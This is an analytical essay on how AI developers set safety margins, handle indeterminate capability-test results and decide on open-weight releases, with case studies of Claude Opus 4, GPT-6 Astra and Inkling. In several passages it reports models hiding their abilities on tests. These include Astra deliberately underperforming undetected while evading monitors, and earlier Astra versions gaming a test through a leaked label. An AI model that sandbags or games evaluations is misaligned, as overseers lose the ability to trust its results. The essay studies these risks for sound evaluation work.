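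The band goes on whichever side of the limit protects against the worse mistake. OIML's guide also gives the example of police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has broken a speed limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, they should issue one only when it reads about 107 km/h or more. They let some speeding drivers go to avoid fining innocent ones. For a developer about to publish weights, a false clearance is the worse mistake, so the acceptance limit belongs below the threshold.

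In the worked example, the tolerance limit is 50 percent, the acceptance limit is 32 percent, and the guard band is the 18 points between them. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent would lower the acceptance limit by only 6 points, to 26 percent. But this calculation covers only random error and assumes that the 10 points allowed for elicitation are correct.

### Assumptions that AI tests fail

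OIML limits the method to items with a single measurable property that has essentially one true value. It also assumes that inspectors have corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of and can express what they know about the true value as a probability distribution or an interval.

A steel block whose length must be within a limit fits these conditions well. It has one length, and an engineer who measures it on a warm day knows how much steel expands with heat and can correct the reading. The block also stays the same after the sale and does not react to being measured.

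A capability threshold often has no single value. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or 100 percent of them to make a weapon. These readings differ by a factor of 10,000, and no margin on a test score can make up for not knowing which one applies. The developer has to define the threshold before it can measure whether a model has crossed it.

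Developers also have no equivalent of the formula for the expansion of steel. They know that poor elicitation lowers a score, but often not by how much. There is no established way to convert a score on written questions into a novice's chance of success in a laboratory. The model may recognise the test, and other people can improve the model after its release.

A developer can therefore use a guard band but can't rely on the percentages that go with it. With a margin of two standard uncertainties, the chance that a model at the limit is above a capability threshold could be much higher than the nominal 2.3 percent, depending on the systematic error.

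### From error rates to a probability

The chance that a model is above the threshold depends on how common above-threshold models are, as in the earlier example of 100 models, as well as on the model's test results. A 95 percent upper bound below the threshold therefore does not mean that this chance is 5 percent.

Suppose 10 percent of models like this one are above the threshold, and the measurement procedure detects 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 such models, the procedure would clear 10 of the 100 above the threshold and 720 of the 900 below it. A cleared model therefore has a 10 in 730 chance, or 1.4 percent, of being above the threshold.

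In general, if q is the probability before the test (the prior), m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the probability after clearance is

qm/(qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. With it, the developer can compare a test result with the limit it set earlier. In the earlier invented example, that limit was 1 percent if the developer would learn nothing by waiting, and about 0.05 percent if it would learn the truth. A clearance that leaves a 1.4 percent chance is above both limits.

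OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" but attaches no numbers to this aim. Recall is the share of above-threshold models that the evaluations detect, which is 90 percent in this example. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is only one in three, because the procedure flags 90 models above the threshold and 180 below it. Even if OpenAI gave numbers, outsiders would still need a prior to work out the chance that a cleared model is dangerous.

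The next table shows how much the prior matters, with the false-alarm rate held at 20 percent. The last two columns give the highest miss rate that meets each limit. The number in brackets is how many above-threshold models the procedure would have to catch, without missing any, to show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is no higher than that.

| Chance of being above before the test | Chance after clearance, if the test misses 10% | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 0.05% limit |
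|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | Already met | 4.0% (75 models) |
| 10% | 1.4% | 7.3% (40 models) | 0.36% (831 models) |
| 50% | 11% | 0.81% (370 models) | 0.04% (about 7,500 models) |

A developer can sometimes justify a low prior probability that its model has crossed the threshold, for example if the model is much smaller than older models that turned out to be safe. For a model close to the most capable ones available, 50 percent may be more accurate, and a clearance that would have been reassuring for the smaller model then provides almost no reassurance. Since people can reasonably disagree about the prior, the developer should publish the result for several values.

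### Why counting errors is not enough

With a prior of 10 percent, demonstrating the stricter limit by counting would take 831 models that evaluators already knew to be above the threshold, and far fewer exist. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the European Union's Code of Practice said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each released four models a year, all above the threshold, collecting that many would take almost 14 years. By then, results from the earliest models would be little evidence of how well the procedure worked on the latest. Evaluators can create more cases by hiding known abilities in models, but many versions of one model, altered in the same way, are no more independent than five questions about one protocol.

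A wide margin can reduce the risk of clearing a model that is above the threshold. Suppose that above-threshold models score 60 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, that the others average 30 with a standard deviation of 20, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves. Clearing models that score below 47 gives roughly the error rates used above. Clearing only those below 32 cuts the miss rate from about 10 percent to about 0.3 percent, and a cleared model then has about a 0.05 percent chance of being above the threshold. But the developer would also stop 46 percent of the safe models instead of 20 percent.

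But this result depends on the far tail of the bell curve, which nobody has checked. If 1 in 100 above-threshold models hides its ability well enough to be cleared at any cut-off, then with the cut-off at 32, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is about 0.26 percent, five times the limit. Lowering the cut-off to 20 raises the chance to 0.36 percent, because it stops more safe models but none of those hiding their ability. A margin protects against scores that are somewhat too low, but it helps little when the score no longer depends on the ability.

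Independent lines of evidence offer better protection against that kind of failure. Suppose a model has to pass three independent checks, each of which catches 90 percent of above-threshold models and wrongly stops 20 percent of below-threshold models. About 1 in 1,000 above-threshold models would pass all three, and a model that passed would have about a 0.02 percent chance of being above the threshold. The developer could show that a check misses fewer than 10 percent by testing it on 29 models known to be above the threshold and catching them all. Together, the three checks would stop 49 percent of below-threshold models, about the same share as the wide margin.

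The result depends on whether the checks are independent. If 1 in 100 above-threshold models can get past all three for the same reason, the chance that a cleared model is above the threshold rises to 0.24 percent. Three sets of biology questions, given to the same model by the same team with the same tools, could easily all miss the same ability. A better combination would be a test after worst-case fine-tuning, a laboratory trial with novices, and a comparison of the model's training data and computing power with those of older models. The comparison helps because a model that hides its ability on tests can't change how much computing power went into its training.

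No one can prove that such checks are fully independent, so the developer should not present a figure like 0.02 percent as a measurement in a release decision. The developer can instead list the ways each check could fail, explain why the same failure would not defeat the others, and keep a wide margin on each. The error counts can support an argument that the remaining risk is below 0.05 percent, but they can't establish it on their own.

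### Margins in company frameworks

Several companies recognise in their frameworks that a model should stay some distance below a threshold, but they don't state how far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced reports that, according to the company, quantify risk across all its deployed models. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also provides for outside review of these reports.

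OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and says it will account for this uncertainty. If a model may be sandbagging and OpenAI cannot overcome this, its framework suggests using a conservative upper bound based on results where the model was not holding back. Neither provision specifies a margin in points or a confidence level, and the final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Such judgment can account for facts that a formula would miss, such as a fault in one of the tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI allowed 2 points or 20 for weak elicitation.

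Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that this "safety buffer" is no longer enough, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to choose a margin for a hosted model, because the margin has to last only until the next assessment, whereas a margin for published weights has to cover every later improvement.

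Google also changed how it may respond when a model sets off an alert. Under the September 2025 version, if the model was still far from the critical level, Google could add further assessments. Under the April 2026 version, it may also update the alert threshold, provided that the risks remain acceptable. An update can be justified, since a test may turn out to be much easier than the dangerous task it stands for. But the new rule also lets Google change the threshold after seeing a model's score. Google could guard against hindsight by stating in advance what evidence would justify a new threshold, and by applying that threshold only to later models.

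METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, has the clearest treatment of this margin. Under this template, a developer publishes two sets of scores. "Hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimates of how a model at the capability threshold would score. "Early warning thresholds" are lower scores, below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the capability threshold. Outsiders can inspect the margin between the two. In the worked example, the developer would publish an indicator of 50 and an early warning threshold of 32.

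METR also recommends repeating the full tests at least every six months, and whenever a model is trained with four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of hardware. The template leaves most of the scores blank for developers to fill in. For BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, it gives only points of reference: 38.4 percent for the average expert, 33 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 20 percent for the older GPT-4o. Because o1 would not have triggered an early warning set just below the expert average, the template advises a level well below both experts and leading models.

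### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The first is change in the sources of risk, such as improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment. The second is possible error in the assessment, given factors such as weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The third is possible failure of the safeguards, which is close to certain for an open-weight model.

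The requirement to consider historical accuracy is especially useful because it gives companies a reason to retest their old models and keep a record of past mistakes. If a company cleared ten models and later found that better elicitation would have put two of them over the threshold, it should widen its margin for the eleventh.

Signatories also have to elicit a model's capabilities as skilfully as the attackers they are concerned about could. Their report to the European Commission's AI Office must describe their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Code's examples of good practice include large enough samples and measures of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The Code does not set a minimum number of points, a confidence level or a tolerable rate of false clearance.

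A company can avoid some of this work with a relative assessment against an older model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model's scores must be no higher, within a "negligible" margin of error, and the company must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. Meeting this requirement can take many questions. If two models both score 40 percent on separate sets of 100 questions, the new one could still be about 11 points better. Showing that it is at most 2 points better would take about 3,200 questions for each model, or fewer if both answered the same questions and tended to miss the same ones.

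CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must define their risk levels in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. But each company still chooses how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could test the same model, get the same score and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the Code.

The Code is also voluntary, since companies can show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so many developers of open-weight models may not have to set a margin.

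### How reviewers rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

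The weakest area by that measure was risk analysis, which covers risk limits and the thresholds derived from them. Even a company that combined all its competitors' best practices would have scored only 39 percent there. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, there is no target probability for a margin to meet, so nobody can work out whether the margin is wide enough.

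These scores measure what companies have written down. A company might use careful margins internally without publishing them, or publish good rules and ignore them. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, and their review predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks. AI companies cannot yet match the precision of nuclear engineers, but any of them could publish how many points it allowed for weak elicitation.

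The EU Code may improve on the frameworks by requiring companies to estimate the actual risk, whereas they have typically only compared test results with capability thresholds (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). But the public will see only summaries of the companies' reports, with high-level descriptions of the results. A company could therefore give the AI Office a full account of its margin without disclosing it to outside researchers, who might be able to show that it was too small.

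## Decide what to do when the result is indeterminate

Once a developer leaves a margin, some test results neither clear a model nor prove it dangerous. In the worked example, the threshold is a score of 50 percent on a 100-question test, and a model clears only if it scores 32 percent or less. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, the score has to be at least 59 percent, which is too far above 50 for random error to explain. Scores from 33 to 58 percent are indeterminate, and the developer still has to decide what to do with the model.

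### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed" a capability threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. The company would then apply the stronger safeguards attached to that threshold and check that the model had not reached the next one.

To avoid this, Anthropic had to show that it had considered the most likely and harmful forms of attack, that tests gave strong evidence the model lacked the necessary skills, and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get a version without safety training to show those skills. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment.

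Anthropic's rule moves the burden of proof by restricting a model when evidence is lacking. If a developer restricts a model only after someone has shown it to be dangerous, a lack of evidence leads to release, and the developer has little reason to test thoroughly.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are above the threshold. Under the invented bell curves from the previous section, about 394 of the 1,000 would score in the indeterminate range, between 32 and 59 percent, and 46 of those would be above the threshold. A developer that released every model not shown to be dangerous would release 880, of which 46 would be dangerous. A developer that followed the rule would release 486, of which on average fewer than one would be dangerous, but it would also hold back 348 more safe models. If a safe release adds 1 point and a dangerous one subtracts 99, following the rule gives up 348 points and avoids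 losing more than 4,500.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, it released all its models under ASL-2. ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need the higher level of protection, but had improved on proxy tasks for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model at the higher level even if it had not yet shown that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to need practice with them.

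Anthropic divided its tests into "rule-out" tests, which a model has to do badly on to be judged below a threshold, and harder "rule-in" tests, which show that a model has crossed the threshold if it does well. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
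|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without a model, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concern if the model at least matches experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

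Opus 4 would have passed on the planning trial alone, because 2.53 is below 2.8. Anthropic judged that too close to the limit, so in effect it applied a margin it had not stated. Opus 4 exceeded the upper limit on one virology task and fell between the limits on the other. Its score on the weapons questions was well below the level of concern, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

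Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every volunteer in the planning trial also made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill mattered compared with theory, or how a better plan on paper translated into real danger.

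Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, although it could confidently rule out the level above. It therefore released the model under ASL-3. Separate AI models checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of ways to bypass these filters, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the weights from theft, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

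Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections, although both its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own criteria called for additional evaluation. Deloitte's specialists supported that decision by finding Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But only one of the two models with indeterminate scores got the stricter protections, so applying the "cannot rule out" rule still required judgement.

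When Anthropic announced the decision in *Activating ASL3 protections*, it said it might remove the new protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still described the evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now commits it to maintaining or improving them for models with this ability.

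### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra took less than a month and ended in a firmer finding. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find, and develop working exploits for, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Hardened systems have strong protections against attack.

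On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. OpenAI could not wait until release to add safeguards, because the danger at the Critical level includes what a model might do inside the company.

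A perfect score can leave a result indeterminate. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But the flaws were already public, so Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one.

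To reduce this contamination, OpenAI built a replacement set of 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's launch materials, Astra scored 39.0 percent on this set, compared with 11.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

With only 20 flaws, the margin of error on Astra's score could be about 20 points in either direction. The drop from 100 percent is also hard to interpret because the original benchmark gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success. Part of the gap could come from this difference in scoring and part from contamination. The new set gave good evidence that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but nobody had established what score on it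 would correspond to the Critical level.

The expert assessments matched the wording of the threshold much more closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. The specialists then asked it to try the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

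Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found less capability when it gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not break into any fully hardened target. These failures don't cancel out Astra's successes against one browser and one operating system, because they may reflect limited time or tools. A sceptic could cite them, along with the word "many" in the threshold, to argue that those two successes were not enough.

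On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later, after training it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and adding monitors that could stop a task. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first, and that OpenAI expected the restrictions to block some legitimate defensive work.

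OpenAI had been acting on its doubts since 7 August, so the final finding changed less than it otherwise would have. The next such decision may be harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. If later models share this ability, a low score will be weaker evidence that they haven't crossed a threshold.

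### Why the rule costs more for open weights

Both companies treated their models as dangerous and still released them, because they host the models and could add safeguards. For a hosted model, following the rule uses some computing power, blocks some legitimate requests and perhaps delays release by a few weeks.

Suppose releasing a model has a benefit of 1 and, if the model is above the capability threshold, a loss of 99. If the model is hosted, suppose also that safeguards reduce the benefit by 2 percent and prevent 90 percent of the loss. Adding them is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds about 0.02 percent. Withholding an open-weight model gives up the whole benefit of publishing it, so it is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds 1 percent, which is almost fifty times higher.

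An open-weight developer can't reduce this burden by publishing the model with filters, since users can run it without them. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show for ASL-3 that attackers could not reliably get dangerous help from the deployed model, and it acknowledged in a footnote that this might be "difficult or impossible" once the weights were public. The policy's last resort was to withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, which is impossible after the weights are published.

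The usual response to an indeterminate result is to withhold the weights. Anthropic was still unsure about the biology threshold nine months after it released Opus 4. An open-weight model withheld that long could lose most of its value, so waiting for a clear result can amount to never publishing it.

### Pressure on the people who read the evidence

Neither case shows what happens when admitting doubt would mean cancelling a release. The people who interpret the tests usually work for the company that wants to launch the model, and they have a lot of discretion. They can decide that a high score came from contamination, that the model's lack of one skill would stop an attacker, or that a result just inside the limit is good enough. Anthropic's planning trial gave a ratio below its published limit, and a team under more pressure could have cited that limit and cleared Opus 4.

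The way developers word their thresholds makes it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed one. Showing that a model enables a novice to make a weapon requires evidence about every step, while arguing that it does not requires only one step where the model seems to fail. Someone who finds that second conclusion convenient can therefore reach it honestly, by giving a real gap in the evidence too much weight.

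Clearing even a small fraction of indeterminate models under pressure can undo most of the strict rule's protection. In the example of 1,000 models, about 0.05 percent of the models that the strict rule clears are dangerous. If evaluators gave in to pressure and also cleared one in ten of the indeterminate models, chosen at random, about 0.9 percent of all cleared models would be dangerous.

There is little direct evidence that the consequences of a finding have influenced the finding itself. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It also reported that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with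 the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so finding that the model had crossed the threshold might have required little extra work. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have read the evidence the same way if that finding had meant cancelling the launch.

One remedy is to give the decision to people who have no stake in whether the model is released. Another is to make a hold cheaper. If a developer plans from the start to host the model whenever the result is unclear, its evaluators can report doubt without costing the developer all its revenue from the model.

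### Replacing the yes-or-no threshold with an argument

Anthropic responded by relying less on fixed thresholds. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had taken precautions for its own models, but this uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

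Anthropic's current policy calls for "a strong argument" instead of a set of test scores. For models that could help novices make weapons, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

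This keeps the burden of proof on the developer and lets it weigh evidence that no single score captures. It is also less binding, because Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard alone. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

For an open-weight release, a similar argument would have to hold without any safeguards, so the developer would need to show either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that releasing it would add little to what attackers can already do. An ambiguous result supports neither claim, so a developer asked for an argument instead of a score would still have to decide what to do.

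### Intermediate warning levels

A developer can also set warning levels below the final threshold and attach an action to each. These levels should depend on measurable quantities, such as how long novices take to finish a step or how often an expert has to correct the model. The following hypothetical scheme is for a model whose weights the developer hopes to publish.

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
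| The model matches experts on written troubleshooting questions | Begin worst-case fine-tuning and a trial with novices |
| Novices with the model complete more steps, or complete them faster | Release only as a hosted model, with safeguards |
| Novices with the model complete more whole procedures | Hold the weights and apply the strongest safeguards |

In the Active Site laboratory trial, novices with AI models did better on most of the smaller steps but not on the full set of core tasks. A developer with only a final threshold could read that result as clearance for an irreversible release, whereas under the invented scheme it would host the model instead.

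Warning levels make it easier to act on partial evidence, but they also cause more false alarms. Some of the differences in that trial were probably due to chance, so the developer would need to decide in advance how large a difference counts. Early warning levels are still useful to an open-weight developer because trials are slow. If a written test triggers a laboratory study while the model is still in training, the results may arrive before the developer has to decide whether to publish it.

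Developers sometimes act on partial evidence without having stated in advance what evidence would trigger action. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the higher one for novel weapons, and added protections against both. Stating the trigger in advance would let outsiders check whether the company treated the next model the same way.

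### Stopping rules

A developer that gets an unclear result will want to test again. More evidence is usually good, but a developer that keeps testing until a model passes will eventually clear some dangerous ones. If a dangerous model has an independent 10 percent chance of passing each round, it has a 27 percent chance of passing at least once in three rounds and a 41 percent chance in five.

A stopping rule limits this by fixing in advance how many rounds to run and how to combine them. In the worked example, the developer could plan up to three rounds of 100 new questions and score all the answers together. To keep the total chance of error from sampling at 5 percent, it could allow a third of that for each round. With 10 points still set aside for better elicitation, the limits would be as follows.

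| Questions answered so far | Highest score that clears the model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 200 | 32% |
| 300 | 34% |

A model that scored 33 percent throughout would be cleared after the third round. If it scored 40 percent throughout, the result would still be indeterminate, and the developer would keep the weights private. The rule should limit only the search for reassuring results. If an outside researcher shows at any point that the model is more capable than the tests suggested, the developer should act immediately.

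The developer also has to decide what would end a hold. Otherwise, the hold may last forever or end only because people are tired of waiting. The developer could, for example, agree to reconsider after a trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 10 percent of novices succeed with the model's help. By contrast, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet "a Critical standard", but doesn't define that standard. The Astra documents report that the model refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests on one set of tests, but don't specify whether a rate of 80 percent would have stopped the release.

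Developers need some room to correct fixed tests. OpenAI previously set a 30 percent cut-off, based partly on a survey of 20 experts, for a biology test on predicting which proteins bind to each other. Astra scored 0 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test's software. OpenAI had been working on replacements before testing Astra, so it is less likely to have dropped the test because of the result. A developer that replaces a test after seeing a score should publish that score and explain the fault.

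### When developers rewrite the thresholds

Critics object that advance commitments mean little if companies change them when a model nears a threshold. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, appeared in May 2025 on the day TIME reported that Opus 4 would be the first model to trigger ASL-3. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

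After rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised it four more times by July, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a capability threshold. The July version covers a case where AI tools greatly speed up progress, but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, which is meant to detect acceleration. It argued that the constant pace would probably continue.

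Developers reply that these policies were always open to change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, an Anthropic employee notes that the company always kept the right to revise its commitments and had warned that it might drop key ones if competitors did not make similar promises. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that testing methods go out of date and that it found a fixed list of future safeguards too rigid. It defended the narrower security standard by saying that it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, a risk that a few dishonest employees would not much affect.

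These are reasonable grounds for changing a policy, but they don't answer the concern about timing. A company learns the most about a threshold's faults when a model approaches it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from loosening the threshold. Outsiders who see only the new wording can't tell which of these motivated the change. Some changes have also made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust overseeing Anthropic demand an outside review of its risk reports. OpenAI used the same two conditions for the Critical level on 7 August and 1 September, so it did not avoid the Critical finding by redefining the level.

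A developer can limit this problem and still revise its policy if it judges each model under the version in force when testing began. If it finds a serious fault in that version, it can publish the model's result under both the old and new versions and have someone outside the company approve the change. For a hosted model, the developer could reasonably adopt the new version first and have it reviewed later, because it can still tighten access. It should wait for the review before publishing weights.

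## Account for models already available and for other developers

A developer that cannot show its model is below the capability threshold may still have a reason to publish it. If equally capable open-weight models are already available, attackers can use those, so one more release adds little danger. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it published gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines relied mainly on it when it published its Inkling models in July 2026.

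### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk of intentional misuse that an open model adds to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds no risk by this measure, even if its answers look alarming. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that some of the same researchers had already recommended this approach in a policy brief.

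The framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

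Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those studies did not demonstrate an added risk, which does not mean the studies showed there was none. In their own preliminary analysis, they thought open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images, because people could easily adapt open models to depict a particular victim.

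A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date. The finding on software flaws, for example, assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026, researchers at Anthropic had concluded that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

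In the break-even rule, L, the loss from a wrong release, should exclude harm that existing models already make possible. With the earlier benefit of 1 and loss of 99, the tolerable chance of a wrong release was 1 percent. If existing models already make 90 percent of the harm possible, the release adds a loss of only 9.9, and the limit rises to about 9 percent. But if they also provide 90 percent of the benefit, the release adds a benefit of only 0.1, and the limit returns to 1 percent. A developer that counts only the added harm should therefore count only the added benefit. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh harm against benefit, so it can't settle a release decision by itself.

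### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026, and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so Thinking Machines mainly considered whether the releases would add "material incremental risk" beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models would make a harmful ability easier to use, since they accept images and sound and people can customise them.

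The company itself tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tried a wide range of harmful requests, including text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tested the model's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the areas that matter most for a capability threshold. None of the four found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models pose.

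Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by also training it to improve at biology and hacking.

The general scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) support the company's conclusion. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, scored higher than Inkling on all ten reasoning, coding and agent tests with results for both. A model so consistently behind a public rival is unlikely to be far ahead of it at hacking. But the card's safety scores measure how the model responds to harmful and harmless requests, and users can change those responses by retraining it. The card contains no scores for biology or hacking, so outsiders can't work out how close Inkling came to its rivals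 or to a fixed level of danger. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the card much shorter than those American AI companies usually publish.

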